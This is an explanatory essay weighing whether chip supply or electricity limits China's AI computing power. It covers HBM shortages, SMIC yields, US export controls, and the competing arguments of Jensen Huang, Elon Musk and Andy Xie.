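# Whether chips or electricity limit China's AI computing power

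## What it means for chips or electricity to be the limit

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised processors, which companies house by the thousand in data centres. The total calculation those processors can do, known as compute, limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it at once. Compute requires both chips and electricity, and industry observers disagree about which one limits China. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that abundant energy makes up for chips. According to investingLive, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, believes electricity is becoming the main constraint. By contrast, the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) says a Chinese company could in principle build a hundred-megawatt campus within a year but could not fill it with AI chips.

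"Limit" has an exact meaning in this dispute, though it takes some knowledge of the hardware to state it.

### What an AI chip contains

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a data centre buys. An AI chip's package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's data and move it into and out of the logic dies. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies. They then mount the HBM beside the logic dies on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of fine copper paths, because memory wired through an ordinary circuit board delivers data too slowly. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM, according to the research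 organisation Epoch AI.

A chip designed around high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is useless without it, so the number a country can make depends on whether it runs out of logic dies or HBM stacks first. A manufacturer with enough logic dies for a million chips but enough HBM for only 200,000 can ship 200,000. Some of the disagreement about whether China has "plenty of chips" arises because one person may be thinking of logic dies and another of finished chips. Epoch AI names HBM as the part in short supply for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

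### How to count compute

Chips differ so much in performance that their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022 and was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides the highest number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, without the shortcut of skipping zeros, by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. It then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second, counts as about half an H100-equivalent.

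This measures a chip's theoretical speed. Real speed also depends on memory, the links between chips and software. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives specifications that make an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, worth 0.76 of an H100. This comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic because the 910C lacks the 8-bit format. The paper also cites tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that put the chip at about 0.6. Theoretical speed is still good enough for comparing national totals, which differ by much more than these two estimates do.

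Arithmetic speed can mislead more seriously when a chip spends its time waiting for data. The relevant figure then is memory bandwidth, the highest rate at which data can pass between a chip's memory and its computing units. Whether it matters depends on the job. When a language model takes in a user's prompt, a stage known as prefill, it does a great deal of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, and a chip with slow memory loses little. When the model writes its answer, a stage known as decode, it has to read through its stored parameters again for each new word or fragment of a word. Suppose those parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the chip can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. It can get through them 40 times a second, so a user receives at most 40 fragments a second, and faster arithmetic would not change that. (A chip can serve many users from the same reading, which raises its total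 output but not the speed each of them sees.)

Huawei is less far behind by this second measure. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak 4-bit arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950DT, but only twice the memory bandwidth, 8 terabytes a second against 4. Huawei has also designed around its shortage of HBM. Epoch AI believes that a sister chip, the 950PR, uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead, which suits it to prefill and leaves the HBM for chips that do decode. A count in H100-equivalents doesn't include these factors, so it somewhat overstates Huawei's disadvantage on work that depends heavily on memory, though it also leaves out the disadvantage of Huawei's weaker software.

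### The relation between chips and power

A chip does nothing until it has power, and power does no calculation without a chip. That gives a simple relation:

*usable compute = performance per chip × the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power needed per chip)*

The last term has to include all the power a data centre uses to run a chip. A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw continuously, 700 watts for Nvidia's H100 and 1,000 for its newer B200. Epoch AI estimated the additional power from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The rest of the server raises the chip's draw by a factor of 1.53, network switches and other computing equipment raise that total by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so a 1,000-watt chip needs about 2.4 kilowatts at the site.

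ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives the example of a 400-megawatt data centre, which can power just under 30,000 of Nvidia's DGX H200 servers. At eight chips per server, that is about 240,000 chips using some 1.7 kilowatts each, which matches the result of applying the 2.44 multiplier to a 700-watt chip. An owner with 100,000 of these chips would leave more than half of the site's power unused, while an owner with 400,000 would need another site to run them all.

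Imaginary Country A, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, has 1 million chips and 5 gigawatts of power at its data centres. Each chip performs like one H100 and needs 2 kilowatts in all. The country has enough power to run 2.5 million chips but owns only 1 million, so its usable compute is 1 million H100-equivalents and 3 gigawatts go unused. Adding another gigawatt of supply would not increase its compute, but adding 100,000 chips would increase it by 100,000 H100-equivalents.

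Country B also has 5 gigawatts, but it has 4 million of the same chips. It can power only 2.5 million of them, so the other 1.5 million sit unused. Another 100,000 chips would add no computing power, while another gigawatt would add 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Chips are what economists call the binding constraint in Country A, and power is the binding constraint in Country B. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output, so adding more of it raises output and adding more of anything else does not. Country A could go from 5 gigawatts to 500 and still have 1 million H100-equivalents. China has roughly 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, about two and a half times the American total by the University of Washington's figures. This is good evidence that China doesn't lack power, but not that it will have a lot of compute. Patel made the same point to Huang, arguing that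 if China has so much energy to spare, every additional chip it receives adds to its compute.

The relation also shows which qualities of a chip matter. In Country A, performance per chip matters, and wasting electricity matters little because the country has power to spare. In Country B, output does not depend on the number of chips. It equals the available power multiplied by performance per watt, the calculation a chip delivers for each unit of power it draws. Replacing every chip with one that does twice the work on the same power would double either country's output. Chips that did the same work on half the power would not raise Country A's output, but they would raise Country B's from 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 4 million. Country B would then be running every chip it owns, and its limit would be chips instead of power.

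"Power available" means power connected to a data centre, which can be far less than a country's plants are able to generate. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States has the electricity but has difficulty getting it to the sites. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at full power. That is under 1% of China's generating capacity, but most of that capacity has other users, and a wind farm in the desert can't supply a data centre without a line to it.

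Companies in the same country can face different limits. One may have a finished building but no chips, while another has chips on order but no grid connection. To say that chips or power "limit" a country therefore means that more of that input, added across the whole country, would raise its total computing power. Unused chips are also rarer than the example of Country B suggests, because suppliers can sell to other customers. Huang told Patel that if a customer's data centre is not ready, Nvidia may serve somebody else first.

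### Three questions that get mixed up

What limits China's compute, what limits American compute, and which country will have more are separate questions, but people often argue as if answering one settled the others.

Whether chips or electricity limit China depends on how the chips it can get compare with the power it can connect, regardless of the state of the American grid. Answering the same question for the US requires American figures, and specialists disagree about the result. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) lists electricity supply and local politics as major constraints on new American data centres. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 analysis arguing that power is less of a bottleneck in the US than most people think. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, took a similar view in a March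 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and expected the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to become the main constraint on AI compute by 2030.

If the pessimists about the American grid are right, the United States is something like Country B, and if China is short of chips, it is something like Country A. Country B has two and a half times as much compute as Country A, despite its power shortage.

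Much of the discussion about electricity and the "AI race" overlooks the difference between what limits a country's computing power and how much it has. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) uses the popular phrase "electron gap" for China's lead in building power supply, which is a real lead but only in one input. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes electricity as Washington's "shortest stave" and possibly one of the biggest factors in who wins. The image fits a binding constraint well, because a barrel can hold water only up to its shortest stave. But one barrel's shortest stave can be taller than another's, so the US could be limited by electricity and still have more computing power than China.

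*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. Those figures date from April 2025 and count supercomputers by location, though their users may be in another country. Chinese companies can rent compute abroad, but that compute runs on another country's grid, so China's electricity surplus doesn't help them power it.

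Which country will have more computing power in future depends on how fast each one's scarce input grows and how much computation each unit of it provides. A country with no new electricity can still increase its computing power by replacing its chips, since the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. Two years at that rate would take Country B from 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 4.9 million on the same 5 gigawatts. To match that with its existing type of chip, Country A would need nearly five times as many chips as it has now. It would also need 9.8 gigawatts to run them, and its ability to build power quickly would then become an advantage. Surplus electricity that a country cannot use today can therefore become useful later, provided it gets the chips.

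### What US export controls restrict

US export controls, which require a licence to supply China with certain goods, limit chips rather than electricity. They cover finished AI chips above set performance thresholds, chipmaking tools, and HBM, which Chinese designers need to complete most of their own high-end chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controlled tools notably include the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML, which manufacturers use to print the most advanced chips. All three restrictions reduce the number of chips China can own. The restrictions on tools also limit the performance of each Chinese-made chip, because Chinese factories cannot pack transistors as densely without the best machines.

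## The case that electricity will decide

US export controls do not restrict China's power supply, and some of the best-known people in the AI industry think, for different reasons, that this supply will eventually matter more than chips. Huang argues that a country with enough electricity can make do with weaker chips. Musk expects that China will get good chips as well, and that other countries will then lack the electricity to keep up. OpenAI is concerned about the American grid. The Shanghai economist Andy Xie believes AI services will become so alike that the country with the cheapest electricity will sell the most. All of them start from the same facts about electricity, which few people dispute.

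### China's electricity lead

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Yew and Wen, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States. Its generating capacity, the most its plants could produce at once, was about 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, up from about 3,350 a year earlier. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, China's output averaged about 1,210 gigawatts, a little under a third of that capacity, because plants stop for maintenance, demand falls at night and solar panels need daylight.

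| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh |
| The same, as an average over the year | about 1,210 GW | about 500 GW |
| Generating capacity | about 3,890 GW (end of 2025) | roughly 1,350 GW |
| Data centres' use | 170 billion kWh (2025) | 192 billion kWh (2024) |
| Data centres' share of national use | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Projected data-centre use in 2030 | about 800 billion kWh | 649 billion kWh |

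People who compare China and the United States sometimes confuse generating capacity with electricity output. In the February 2026 interview *Elon Musk*, Musk told Patel that China's output would pass three times the American figure that year. To get there from 2.4 times, China would have to generate a quarter more electricity in one year, even if American output didn't grow. Three to one is a more plausible ratio for capacity, and the blog post *Elon Musk* from ChatGPT Is Eating the World uses it that way. In a January podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Musk also put China's solar "production capacity" at around 1,500 gigawatts a year, but that figure refers to the panels its factories could make.

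China's lead is also growing. Yew and Wen report that China added more than three times France's entire generating capacity in 2025, and that its five-year plan calls for another 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. The planned addition is larger than all existing American generating capacity. Wind and solar plants run well below their capacity, but if the renewable part averaged a quarter of its capacity, it would still supply 250 gigawatts. Running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts.

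Data centres take up little of this. The table's figures for them come from Li, who cites official projections for China and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the United States. By 2030 Chinese data centres would need an extra 630 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 6% of what the country generated in 2025. American data centres would need an extra 457 billion, or over 10% of American generation. China could therefore add more computing with less strain on its grid. But so far its data centres use no more electricity than American ones, so the surplus has not yet given China a lead in computing.

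China can also move power over long distances. Li counts 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service by July 2026 and more than 380 gigawatts of transmission capacity between regions. The lines carry electricity from the windy, sunny west to the cities of the east. The government's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme moves data centres closer to the power, at least for work such as model training that doesn't need an instant response. *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an essay by Andrey Pochelyntsev in the state magazine Beijing Review, says building and running a data centre in the west costs 50–70% of what it does in the east. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that coal plants still generate about 70% of the electricity Chinese data centres use. Coal is bad for the climate, but it means the data centres don't depend on the weather.

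### More power in place of better chips

Huang made the fullest version of his case to Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Patel had objected that Chinese factories were stuck at the 7-nanometre process node, and that by some estimates they could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States had. Huang replied that "when you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips", because AI is "a parallel computing problem". Developers divide the work of training or running a model among many chips that calculate at the same time, so a country with weak chips can use more of them. This wastes electricity, but that hardly matters to a country with electricity to spare.

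This argument is attractive because China has enough generating capacity to make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. A million H100s need about 1.7 gigawatts, counting everything at the site. If China's chips did only a tenth of an H100's work on the same power, which is far worse than Huawei's current products, matching those million H100s would take 10 million chips and 17 gigawatts. That is less than half of one per cent of China's generating capacity, but it would be a severe problem in the United States. Paoli's *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct* (2025) reports that Raul Martynek, who runs the data-centre company DataBank, expected the whole country to bring 5 to 7 gigawatts of data centres online in a year. A more realistic assumption is that China's chips do half as much work as an H100 on the same power, in which case it would need 2 million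 of them and 3.4 gigawatts.

On this view, performance per watt matters mainly in America. Huang told Patel that Nvidia works so hard on it because its American customers are short of power, and asked why anyone with free electricity would care. He also thought 7-nanometre chips were good enough in absolute terms. He called them "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and said developers had used Hopper chips to train most of the models then in use. Anthropic had just withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but Huang said even that model had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, of a kind China has in abundance.

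Patel also brought up memory, since older HBM delivers data more slowly. Huang answered that Huawei is a networking company and can link its chips into one large machine, as Nvidia does with the 72 chips in its NVL72 system. Linking chips can help with slow memory, because two chips that each hold half a model can read through it twice as often as one chip could, if the connection between them doesn't slow them down.

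Huang also argued that better manufacturing improves chips by only about 25% a year, while better algorithms can bring tenfold gains, and that half the world's AI researchers are in China. China may well have a strength in software, but that has nothing to do with electricity and would help China just as much if power were scarce.

China can use more chips only if it has them, and Huang mainly asserted that it does. He said that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips, that China had plenty of logic dies and of HBM2, an older generation of memory, and that its factories had spare capacity. He added that China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered". If so, China isn't short of power, but a shortage of chips would also leave data centres empty. Later in the interview he said that America had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else.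 Published estimates of the gap are far smaller, but if he were right, China's energy would have made up for very little so far.

### Better chips later

Musk forecasts that China will have both electricity and chips; he doesn't claim that one can replace the other. *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026), a Business Insider report on the January podcast, quotes him as saying that China will have more power than anyone else "and probably will have more chips". He expected China to "figure out the chips" and, on current trends, to have far more AI compute than the rest of the world.

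Musk also thinks chips are China's limit at present. In the February interview, he told Patel that China had not matched TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, because it lacked an equivalent of ASML, the maker of EUV machines. Without that obstacle, he said, China would be turning out "vast numbers of chips". He expected "pretty compelling" Chinese chips in three or four years, so around 2029 or 2030. In July he told The Economist there was a "good chance" that China would lead the world in AI. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he saw China's lower computing power as the only thing preventing that.

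The forecast depends on which shortage ends first. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, because manufacturers expand once they see the demand. His example was CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting logic dies and memory on an interposer, which was in very short supply until the industry spent two years repeatedly doubling capacity. Power plants and transmission lines take longer to build, and politics can stop them altogether. If chip shortages end quickly and power shortages don't, the country with more power should have the advantage.

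But Huang was describing companies that can buy any machine on the market. TSMC can order more EUV machines from ASML, while China's manufacturers can't order any. Huang's remark that "once you can build one, you can build ten" is less relevant to China's engineers, who still have to invent their first EUV machine. China may well succeed, but how quickly CoWoS expanded is poor evidence of when it will.

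### The American power shortage

Yew and Wen report that OpenAI has told Washington the United States cannot keep its lead in AI while the "electron gap" with China persists and regulation holds up new power plants. They also quote Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who told Congress in 2025 that the country needed "energy in all forms" to win. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk called electrical power the limiting factor for AI and said, according to Fortune, that companies might be making "more chips than we can turn on" before the end of the year.

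He explained the difficulty to Patel a few weeks later. A company that wants a large grid connection must first wait a year for the utility to study the request. It can build its own gas plant instead, but the turbine makers had already sold everything they could produce through 2030. They can't easily expand, because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Solar panels would be quicker, but US tariffs on imported panels are several hundred per cent. When Musk's company xAI needed a gigawatt for its Colossus 2 data centre, it connected a group of turbines, had trouble getting permits in Tennessee and built the power plant across the state line in Mississippi.

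A data centre with its own power plant also needs spare generators to use when others are under repair. Musk said this adds 20–25% to the capacity required. Including that reserve, he estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or roughly three kilowatts each.

Other evidence supports the complaint. Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that it had AI chips "sitting in inventory" because it couldn't find the power to run them (Nolan, 2025, *Is China about to win the AI race?*). Fortune reports that two big data centres in Santa Clara may stand empty for years for the same reason. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Waiting times for critical grid parts have doubled in three years.

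This is good evidence that particular companies are waiting for power, but the case for a national ceiling is weaker. Li treats as a sign of failure the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's finding that American grid operators would be able to serve only about 28% of requests for data-centre connections. Those requests came to more than 1,000 gigawatts, however, and 28% of that is 280 gigawatts, over nine times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need.

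A severe electricity shortage in the United States would help China catch up by slowing American progress, but it would not give China any more chips.

### Cheap power and the price of AI

Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, focuses more on which country can sell compute at a lower price than on which has more of it. He thinks recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu have closed the gap with American ones, and that models are becoming a commodity like steel or aluminium. Customers who see no difference between products choose on price, and competition pushes the price down towards cost. He considers electricity the largest cost, so he concludes that the country with the cheapest power will win.

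He puts the cost of Chinese solar power at about two US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, averaged over a plant's lifetime. Sending the electricity east can double the cost, so he recommends building data centres beside the solar farms. China has begun to do this. In May 2026 a project in the north-western city of Zhongwei started supplying data centres directly from 500 megawatts of solar panels, with 1.5 gigawatts of wind power to follow.

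Chinese state media make a similar case. Li argues that cheap power lowers the cost of running models, which helps Chinese developers sell abroad. In August 2026 two cities in Inner Mongolia, Hohhot and Ulanqab, signed 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan ($20.3 billion) with companies including the chip designer Cambricon and the cloud arm of TikTok's parent, ByteDance. Pochelyntsev, who is more cautious, says the most advanced chips are useless without reliable power. He thinks the hard part is guaranteeing supply at peak hours, since even a brief interruption can destroy expensive equipment.

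Xie's argument goes wrong in claiming that electricity is the main cost. Patel told Musk that energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of owning and running a data centre, and that chips make up most of the rest. At Xie's own price for Chinese solar power, two cents per kilowatt-hour, running one megawatt for a year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours and costs about $175,000. Martynek put the cost of building a data centre in the United States at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and even the lower figure would buy about 57 years of that power.

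If Patel's share is right, a company with free electricity would save 10–15%, and slower or more expensive chips could easily cancel that out. Electricity matters more when chips are inefficient or stay in use for many years, and both may be true in China. Xie's conclusion would be more plausible if chips became very cheap. Even with low prices, though, a seller needs enough computing power to serve its customers.

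### How Huang's position has changed

Huang has described energy's role differently each time he has spoken about it. In early November 2025 he said that "China is going to win the AI race". According to Nolan, he blamed Western cynicism and export restrictions, and pointed to how easily Chinese companies get subsidised power. He soon withdrew the prediction in a statement on Nvidia's X account, describing China as "nanoseconds behind America".

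Later that month he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Paoli reports that he said an American data centre takes three years to build, while China "can build a hospital in a weekend". He also said China had "twice as much energy", which is close to the true ratio for electricity, but that Nvidia was "generations ahead" in chips. He did not suggest then that China's advantage in energy cancelled America's advantage in chips. He made that claim to Patel in April 2026, when he also called China's subsidised power "free".

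Huang's argument that energy makes up for chips does not appear in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, which mentions neither energy nor electricity. He argues instead that the world should build its AI on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, and that open models matter to innovation. The second principle is compatible with his earlier view, since a country short of power has the most to gain from efficient chips, but it is odd to insist on having the most chips after making that argument. He may not have changed his mind, however. As Hendrix (2026) explains in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the senators had called him to answer questions about chips smuggled into China, which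 had little to do with power supply.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Nvidia would earn more if Washington let it sell more chips to China. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting his company's profits at the expense of national security. Musk told Patel that Tesla and SpaceX are both working towards making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. SpaceX also wants to put data centres in orbit, which makes most sense if power on the ground runs short. OpenAI needs electricity for its own expansion, and Schmidt's former company, Google, builds data centres too. Xie is an independent consultant with no obvious product to sell. Li and Pochelyntsev write for publications of a government that opposes the controls.

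These interests don't make the argument wrong. China does generate 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, and Musk knows about turbine shortages because he has had to buy turbines. People on the other side have interests too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls and competes with Chinese developers.

Huang's interest matters more here because we have only his word for the "millions" of Huawei chips. His record gives some reason for caution. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. When House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours in December, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall.

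### What has to be true

Electricity can give China the lead only if its surplus reaches data centres at the hours they need it. The claim that it can is the strongest part of the case, because China already has the power and the long-distance lines, and data centres need only a small share of the national total.

China must also have enough chips to use the power. If its chips are weaker than American ones, it needs more of them, and connecting them must not slow them down much. Huang says China already meets these conditions. Musk's argument requires China to meet them while other countries are still short of electricity. Xie's argument requires customers to stop caring which model they use and electricity to become a much larger part of the cost.

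Finally, the American shortage has to be serious and lasting. Even if American data centres got no additional power for four years, their owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency kept improving at the recent rate of 40% a year, that would multiply American computing power by 3.8. In 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputer performance as China. If that ratio still holds, China would have to multiply its computing power by 19 to catch up in those four years, slightly more than doubling it every year. If American data centres also doubled their power supply over the same period, China would have to multiply its computing power by 38.

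Electricity would not stop China's AI computing power from growing 19-fold. If China has 15% of the world's AI chips, the same as its past share of supercomputer performance, those chips need about 4.5 gigawatts today. Even if its chips became no more efficient, 19 times as much computing power would need 86 gigawatts, only about 2.2% of the country's generating capacity at the end of 2025. But China would also need 19 times as many chips of the kind it has now, or fewer, better ones, and neither Huang nor Musk has offered much evidence that Chinese factories can make them.

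## The case that chip production sets the limit

Analysts who study the chip supply chain doubt that Chinese factories can make nearly that many chips soon, mainly because Huawei is short of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestically made AI computing power. Even if Huang is right that China has plenty of logic dies, the HBM shortage would still leave it short of chips.

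### Printing the logic dies

Factories print dies on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, by projecting patterns onto them with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. TSMC prints the densest layers of its best chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

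A single DUV exposure can't print lines as close together as a 7-nanometre chip needs. SMIC instead splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, so that each new set of lines falls between those already printed. Every extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, or the die is ruined.

Using repeated exposures works, but it has limits. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, which Huawei will probably use for a chip due in late 2028, should increase density by only about 20%. SMIC could increase it further with even more exposures, but this would slow production and cause more defects.

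Defects do the most harm to large dies. If they fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies that escape them, known as the yield, is

*yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area of the die)*

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about one defect per 384 square millimetres. At that rate, a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print, would have a yield of only 12%.

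This helps to explain an odd decision by Huawei. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the two dies in the newer Ascend 950 measure only about 400. At the same rate of defects, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. A wafer has room for roughly 106 of the larger or 176 of the smaller, ignoring waste at the edges, so it would give 19 or 62 good dies. That is enough for nine 910Cs or 31 of the 950s. The 950 has only half the arithmetic speed of an H100, against about three-quarters for the 910C, but the wafer would still provide 16 H100-equivalents instead of 7. (Real yields may be better, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest.)

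Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the 950 would be less powerful than the chip before it. It suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make high-performing AI chips in quantity, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones. Based on the arithmetic above, Huawei may instead have given up some speed per chip to get more computing power from each wafer. But it would have had less reason to do so if SMIC's yields were as good as TSMC's. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's 7-nanometre yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

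Huawei obtained about 2.9 million TSMC-made dies through intermediaries, in breach of US export controls. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that this was enough for 800,000 of the older, one-die Ascend 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. TSMC says it complied with the rules, and it has stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese firm through which the orders came. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study from September 2025, Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of these dies to run out within nine months.

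SMIC must now make nearly all of Huawei's logic dies, and it probably can. Dylan Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Even with the poor yields in the example, 1.5 million chips of the 950's design would need only 4,000 wafers a month, about 7% of the 2026 figure. SMIC also has to make phone processors and AI chips for other Chinese designers, but it would still have plenty of capacity for Huawei's AI chips. Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, the fourth most of any company in the world.

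### Making the memory

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through each memory die and fills them with copper to carry signals up and down the stack. It grinds the wafers to a thickness of a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts out the dies and bonds eight or twelve of them into a stack. None of this needs the densest transistors, but there are many chances to fail, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If a factory gets each layer right 96% of the time, 72% of its eight-layer stacks will work. At 84% per layer, only a quarter will work.

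Those results are close to the yields that sources gave Reuters for the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix, and for ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory manufacturer. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites the Reuters report of 28 October, which put SK Hynix's yield at around 70% and CXMT's at 20–30% on HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. At a 25% yield, a manufacturer needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to produce the same number of usable stacks.

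Huawei has so far relied mostly on foreign memory. The United States announced export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Chinese companies had expected the rules. By Dylan Patel and colleagues' count, they obtained 13 million HBM stacks in all, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million between the announcement and the deadline.

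Epoch AI has estimated how much of that stock is left. It assumes that Huawei received 80%, or 10.4 million stacks. A 910B takes four stacks and a 910C takes eight, and about one package in five fails during assembly. The chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would therefore have used 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 of the 910C. Huawei may also have used smuggled memory in 2025, which would leave enough of the stock for 150,000 more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026 and then depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory.

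CXMT's progress is therefore especially important. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities, which could ease the shortage. According to Popa, CXMT has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expects to begin limited production by the end of December 2026. One source said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees the decision to go ahead despite low yields as a sign of how short of memory China is.

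Four weeks later, on 25 November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that still no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the source.

CXMT isn't short of money. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times the figure a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Part of the increase came from higher prices for ordinary DRAM, which is scarce worldwide. Those prices may slow CXMT's move to HBM, because every wafer it uses to make HBM, at a 25% yield, is one it can't use to make ordinary memory that sells at record prices. CXMT might still make the move because it is under heavy political pressure to supply Huawei.

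The shortage is already raising the prices of AI chips. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and others had raised their prices sharply because of the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Chinese summary of the report, 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, gives the figures. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for the Ascend 950DT, 20–50% above its quotes of two months before. The price of the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 even though it probably contains no HBM, so the shortage seems to extend beyond HBM.

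The 950DT costs 250,000 yuan, or about $37,500. That is nearly as much as Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI puts at $40,000 and which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast. Customers would be unlikely to pay this much for the 950DT if their problem were finding electricity for the chips they already had.

### Tools China can and can't buy

The controls on chipmaking tools affect some steps much more than others. The table combines Epoch AI's list of stacking tools with what Dylan Patel and colleagues found about lithography and bonding in 2025.

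| Step | Main suppliers | Can Chinese factories buy the tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the finest patterns with EUV light | ASML | No |
| Printing 7 nm patterns with repeated DUV exposures | ASML | Yes, some older models |
| Etching vertical holes for stacking | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | From Tokyo Electron, but not Lam |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | No, the rules restrict these tools |
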